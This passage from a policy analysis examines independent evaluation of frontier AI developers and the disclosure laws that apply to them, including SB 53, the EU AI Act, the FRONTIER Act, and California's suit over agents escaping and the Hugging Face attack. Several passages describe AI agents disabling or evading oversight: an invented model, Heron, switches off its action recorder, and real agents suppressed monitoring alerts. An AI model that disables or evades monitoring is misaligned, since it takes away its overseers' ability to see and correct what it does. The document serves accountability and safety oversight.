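The entries for Faculty are based on what Reuters reported in October. Anthropic has a separate arrangement with METR that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, which goes further than any of OpenAI's four arrangements. In Global Security Mag, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the METR arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people had been asking for.

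OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators are short. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises to find out how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

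METR's work is narrower than METR wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope.

#### Who pays

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each evaluator's task in some detail but not what OpenAI pays, and neither Mother Jones nor NPR mentions payment. Without that information, readers can't properly judge an evaluator's independence. A flat fee agreed in advance, for example, would be much less worrying than the prospect of a large contract next year if this one goes well.

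METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It relies on donors, and announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much money, it can publish an unwelcome report without worrying about how to pay its staff. But donors can also be biased. Those who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming results, and some also own shares in developers. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Evaluators should therefore name their donors as well as their customers.

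Goodfire has closer ties to the industry. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its agreement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. That seems right, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly a check on the company.

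Faculty's owner, Accenture, announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Such ties can influence even honest people, which is why auditors may not sell consulting to the companies they audit. The partnership does not show that Faculty would hide a fault, but the open letter's condition on other business would probably exclude Faculty unless the partnership were too small to matter to Accenture.

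Each developer could pay a compulsory share into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire and assign evaluators. This would remove much of the problem, because no evaluator would depend on pleasing the company it examined. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, already works in roughly this way.

#### Employee-like access

Most criticism of OpenAI's agreements concerned Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, listed the gaps in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She said the evaluators had narrow assignments, only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read staff messages on Slack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw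 quietly. Thezvi said none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though he was pleased that the agreements existed at all and praised the choice of partners.

OpenAI defended the agreements to NPR by pointing out that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could get formal statements from the company about things they had heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were testing.

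She has a point about the claims being tested. An evaluator studying whether training encouraged deception needs the training records and may have little use for thousands of office messages. But people write things like "let's turn the alarm off until Friday" in messages, and a report to management is unlikely to include them. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI for calling the access employee-like in September, when no one required it to promise that much.

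### Apollo's rules

Apollo published some of the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Its researchers may study only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or reveal intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable to the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

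OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, even when that material is evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

Apollo will test four claims: training did not encourage models to work against OpenAI, strong tests do not provoke them to do so, they have not tried it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal an attempt. Publishing the claims beforehand has some of the benefit of registering a drug trial, because readers will notice if the reports leave one out.

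The rule about employees is stricter. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it slowed training. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It has to find independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

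This protects the company from gossip by an engineer who may have misunderstood what happened. It also gives readers an attestation that OpenAI will have to answer for if it proves false, which is better than an anonymous remark. But OpenAI may be able to guess who talked, and an engineer who knows this may not mention the monitor at all. The proof may also be in records from outside the agreed period.

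The rule about unapproved employees is worse. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can reasonably want to know where its secrets go, but an employee worried about her manager is unlikely to speak up if OpenAI has to be involved first. She needs a way to reach the evaluator confidentially. The evaluator could still be barred from publishing her claims without proof.

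### Removing details without controlling conclusions

A possible compromise in the dispute over publication is to let the company remove dangerous or secret details, but not alter the conclusions or hide that it removed something. An investor's opinion article in Financial Express argues for much the same arrangement. Under that proposal, the company could challenge mistakes and supply more evidence. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide which dangerous details to leave out, and the public report would record the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement.

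Suppose an evaluator at Northgate writes that Heron switched off its recorder in 12 of 4,000 sessions by sending a malformed entry, and that the company's monitor missed 9 of them. Northgate could remove the mention of the malformed entry, since an attacker might copy the trick, and note that it had removed a method for security reasons. It could not remove the monitor's 9 misses, or replace the sentence with a statement that Heron behaved well in 99.7% of sessions. That figure is accurate but omits the monitor's failure to catch three-quarters of the attempts.

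Apollo's terms come close to meeting this rule. OpenAI's approval of METR's post in June did not come close, and neither did the October summary, whose redactions the evaluators could not disclose. The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which shows that the rule is workable.

The rule is weakest when almost all the evidence is secret. A report could then consist of only a verdict and notes about missing passages, and readers would have to trust the evaluator completely. It would help to let another team read the unredacted version. A time limit on the redactions would also help, since training secrets lose value as models become obsolete.

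Sometimes the conclusion itself is dangerous to publish right away. If an evaluator announces that a simple trick gets anyone past a model's biological weapons safeguards, people may go looking for the trick. Security researchers handle this problem by telling the software's maker first and commonly publishing after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the fault. A similar deadline would let an AI developer delay publication of such a finding but not prevent it. OpenAI's agreements include periods of this kind.

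Companies will also try to stretch the definition of a secret. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If the developer makes the final decision, it will be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret. An outside reviewer should therefore settle disputes, and do so quickly enough that the report doesn't appear months after the model's release.

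SecureBio protects its conclusions in another way, by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's when it is safe to do so. This keeps its findings from being quoted out of context and lets readers compare the two accounts. SecureBio also corrects its account publicly if it finds a mistake or changes its mind. Publishing separately in this way reveals none of the developer's secrets and would be a sensible minimum even for a short evaluation.

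Rules about editing can't restore records the evaluator never received or sentences it left out for fear of losing access. METR and Redwood's inquiry had both problems to some degree, as its investigators reported. A developer that wanted people to believe its evaluators would let them return after a critical report. It would also announce publicly whenever it stopped working with one, as listed companies do with auditors.

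## What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union and California now require frontier developers to make certain disclosures, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law of this kind, though a bill is before Congress. Developers began publishing most of their safety information because they had promised to, and some of those promises, such as the White House Accord, have no legal force.

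### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It matters well beyond the state because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A company is a frontier developer under the Act if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, and only they face the Act's civil penalties.

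A large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company has to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change and the reason for it within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Neither document has to reveal the model's size, its data or how the company trained it.

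The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes any harm a chatbot does by flattering lonely people, even millions of them.

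#### What only the state sees

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public gets an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027.

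Northgate, the invented company with the internal model Heron, would have to tell Californians very little about the model. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. If Northgate were a large developer, it would have to describe in its framework how it manages internal models in general, and send the state a summary of Heron's risks. Heron twice switched off a program that recorded its actions. Northgate would have to report this only if Heron had used deception to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Heron apparently switched the program off just because it was slowing Heron down, so the state might never find out.

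Another gap in the definition of an incident is that a developer has to report unauthorised access to its weights only if the access results in death or bodily injury. By then a thief may have had the model for months, and officials will have missed the period when a warning would have been most useful.

The Act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about a disabled monitor cannot rely on it, although other employment laws may help her.

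#### Penalties

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

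Requiring companies to follow their own rules turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A promise to test models "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for 20 days. The state can penalise a company for not having a compliant framework, but the Act doesn't set a minimum standard of safety that the framework must achieve.

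### Three audiences in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to matching each disclosure to the people who need it. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has applied to developers of general-purpose models, regardless of their revenue.

Regulators can demand more information than anyone else. A developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's design and number of parameters, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the sources of the data, and the amount of computing used in training. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

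Businesses that build the model into their own products get a separate document. A firm making a legal assistant, for example, needs to know what the model can and can't do, how to connect to it, and what kinds of data it was trained on to meet its own legal duties.

Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). In its template for the summary, the AI Office asks them to name the main public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% by volume. They also have to say whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models.

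A novelist would still not learn whether a developer had trained a model on her book. Kochetkov studied 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued between 2019 and 2026 and found no general duty to acknowledge authors whose works a developer had used. He describes the EU summary as the only routine source of information for people who want to know whether a developer respected their refusal to have their work used.

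Developers who release a model as free and open-source and publish its weights do not have to prepare the documents for regulators and businesses, but they must still publish the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

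Developers can show that they comply with these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the riskiest models agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

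The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### New York, Illinois and what no law requires

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

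A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system released to Californians since the start of 2022, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Law | Main disclosures | Must the developer release weights? | Must it publish a full account of its methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
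| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports for the public; incidents and internal risks for the state | No | No |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data for the public | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Data summary for the public; separate documents for regulators and businesses | No | No, though regulators can ask for a detailed one |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reports | No | No |
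| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Safety framework, transparency reports and redacted audits for the public; incidents and unredacted copies for officials | No | No |

Legislators have thus mostly required developers to disclose a model's dangers but not the recipe for making it, which is where the arguments from risk and power would draw the line. The exception is that only the EU gives officials a legal right to a detailed description of training as a matter of routine. SB 53 gives California officials no such right if they want to know, for example, whether automated graders had seen a model's reasoning.

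### Who can challenge a redaction

In both American and European law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method easily qualifies. An embarrassing fact, such as a filter having been off for six weeks, fits this definition much less easily because a rival could do nothing useful with it.

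SB 53 lets a developer remove passages from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years.

This arrangement is weak because the developer decides what to redact, and its decision is usually final. It does not have to send the state an unredacted copy, and the Act gives readers no way to contest a redaction. The attorney general could argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary, but would first need some reason to suspect that it was.

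The chemical disclosure law that Congress passed after Bhopal is stricter. A company that withholds a chemical's name from the public has to give the Environmental Protection Agency the name and its reasons for withholding it. Anyone can then petition the agency to review the claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim can be fined. A similar procedure for AI would let a university researcher or a journalist question a suspicious gap in a safety report without seeing the withheld information. The agency handling these claims would have to pay for staff who could tell a valuable training method from an excuse, but it would have to settle only disputed claims.

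In Europe, regulators can see the secret material, so disputes are mainly about what the public gets. Someone who thinks a data summary is too vague can complain to the AI Office but cannot demand the full list from the developer. In a copyright lawsuit, a judge can order a company to show its training data to the other side's lawyers and experts, who must keep it confidential. That helps an author who can afford to sue, but not one who needs the information to decide whether suing is worthwhile.

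### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Some companies object to mandatory disclosure on constitutional grounds. At the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court.

AB 2013 requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. The law applies to small companies as well as large ones and has no explicit exception for trade secrets.

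xAI argued that its choice of data was a valuable secret and that making it public would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was too vague to follow and forced the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. California answered that the law required only general facts, which a developer could provide without revealing anything a rival could copy, and which help people judge the systems they use.

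The property argument has some support in earlier cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it publishes secrets it had promised to protect. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. The amount of detail matters a great deal in such cases, because a complete list of ingredients in order of quantity is close to a recipe, unlike a warning that noodles contain peanuts.

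The speech argument depends on what the law makes a company say. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that Ohio could make a lawyer state in his advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Courts have since generally allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if the burden is reasonable. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's X in its challenge to another California law, which made social networks report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to take positions on contested political questions.

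Disclosing whether a dataset includes licensed books is much more like disclosing a lawyer's costs than disclosing a definition of hate speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed, partly because it had described its secrets in general terms without showing which of them the law would expose. The ruling was not a final decision in the case, and a developer that identified a specific secret might do better.

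SB 53 may be somewhat more open to this objection, because people disagree about whether AI poses catastrophic risks. However, the Act lets each company describe its approach in its own words and does not require it to say that its models are dangerous.

### Whether developers comply

In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported an early test of the EU's training data summary requirement in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They looked for published summaries and found five to assess, mostly from developers of open-source models. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, a Swiss public model, which received top marks throughout. The one for Microsoft's Phi model failed.

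They found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about data in other documents, which falls well short of what the template requires. This may be partly because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline does not cover newer models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began.

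Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the companies were taking advantage of a gap in enforcement. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Their finding therefore covers a period when nobody could fine these companies. Small teams still managed to write the summary, which weakens any claim that it is too burdensome. Frontier developers have far more data to describe and more lawsuits to fear, but they also have far more staff.

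#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

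Most of the case is about OpenAI's conduct rather than its disclosures. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office refers to at least 80 incidents. If these allegations are true, publishing everything immediately would not have cleared OpenAI of fault.

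California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with untrue assurances of strict controls and constant oversight, and that it has not given the state enough information. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's statement that the scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's allegation, via the news site CyberScoop, that OpenAI had supplied little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

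OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. No court has yet assessed either side's account.

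The two accounts of OpenAI's openness may both be partly right, since a company can publish a long report on one attack and still decline to answer questions about 79 others. The independent report by METR and Redwood is useful evidence about Hugging Face, but it could not satisfy a subpoena about other incidents.

The reported claims rest on broad laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 would have been a poor fit for the attack, since its definition of an incident mostly requires physical injury or damage on a huge scale, and its penalties are small. A subpoena and a general law against deceiving the public may be stronger tools for a determined state than a statute written for AI.

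The suit also shows that a developer's disclosures can be used against it. Associated Press notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that had looked less carefully, or kept quiet, would have given him less to use. This is a good argument for making such reports compulsory, because companies willing to disclose problems would then be at less of a disadvantage to those that would rather stay silent. Legislators could also reduce penalties for developers that report promptly, without excusing the conduct itself.

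### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Much of the wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the bill adds outside checks.

All frontier developers would publish a report when they released a model, including the results of their risk assessments. Developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would count as large. Each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other,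 and the auditor's payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would examine both internal and released models and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for it to be softened first. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access.

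These rules would remove several powers developers now hold over evaluators. But a company would still choose its own verifier from the licensed firms, and could favour a lenient one. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to act.

The bill's safety standard is more doubtful. Verifiers would have to judge whether, given a developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This is a political question, and Congress would be leaving it to private firms that the developers pay.

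The bill's rules on incidents and redactions are stricter than those in California's SB 53. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and the theft of weights would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the department an unredacted copy. Each day of a continuing violation could cost another $1 million. The bill's rule on false statements is weaker, however. It would punish only a knowingly false statement in the report on a new model, whereas SB 53 covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

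#### Displacing state law

Differences like this matter because Section 9 of the original bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In a summary of the bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) says it would displace state law only on the subjects the bill itself regulates. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the businesses that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

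An earlier draft of the wider package, the Great American AI Act, went further. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the draft would displace AB 2013, California's rule on training data. No federal rule would have replaced it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its treatment of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

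Companies have a fair case for a single set of rules. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that conflicting state requirements could be especially costly for small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, responding to a proposed three-year bar on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers' concern applies less to frontier safety laws, because they exempt small companies from most duties and a large developer can write one report that satisfies the strictest state.

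On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version that would displace only weaker state laws, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". Courts would still sometimes have to decide which law protects people better. If a state gave developers 15 days to report an incident but then published the report, while federal law required a confidential report within 72 hours, the state's rule would be slower but would inform more people.

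The bill has not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### A floor or a ceiling

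Many of these provisions resemble what Anthropic proposed in July 2025. The company wanted the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and release a system card with each model, subject to reasonable redactions. It argued for light and flexible rules because testing methods become outdated within months, and presented the plan as an interim step while better standards developed.

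SB 53, which became law less than three months later, goes beyond the proposal by requiring incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk, but its main duties are narrower in which companies they cover. Anthropic suggested, as examples, thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. If meeting either one is enough, they would cover a company that spends billions on a powerful model and sells nothing. SB 53's main duties depend only on revenue, and the FRONTIER Act has both revenue and spending thresholds that a company must meet. Such a company could therefore avoid the most important duties under either, even though its models would be among the hardest for outsiders to examine.

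Light duties of this kind can hold every large developer to a minimum that it can't abandon when a rival cuts corners, and can give officials the evidence to decide whether to ask for more. But they become the most the law requires if companies use them to argue that the problem is solved, or if a national law prevents anyone from adding to them.

An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane describing a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. Companies that help write the first laws may be able to keep later laws similar.

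So far, though, the duties have grown. Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped, and in September 2026 OpenAI supported a federal version, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Each law gave the next legislature something to build on, as a minimum standard should. The original Section 9 would probably have stopped states from adding to these duties, while Trahan's revision would let them continue.

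As training methods improve, developers need less computing to produce a model of the same ability, so dangerous models may eventually fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if a small company learned to cheaply build a model that only the largest companies can build today.
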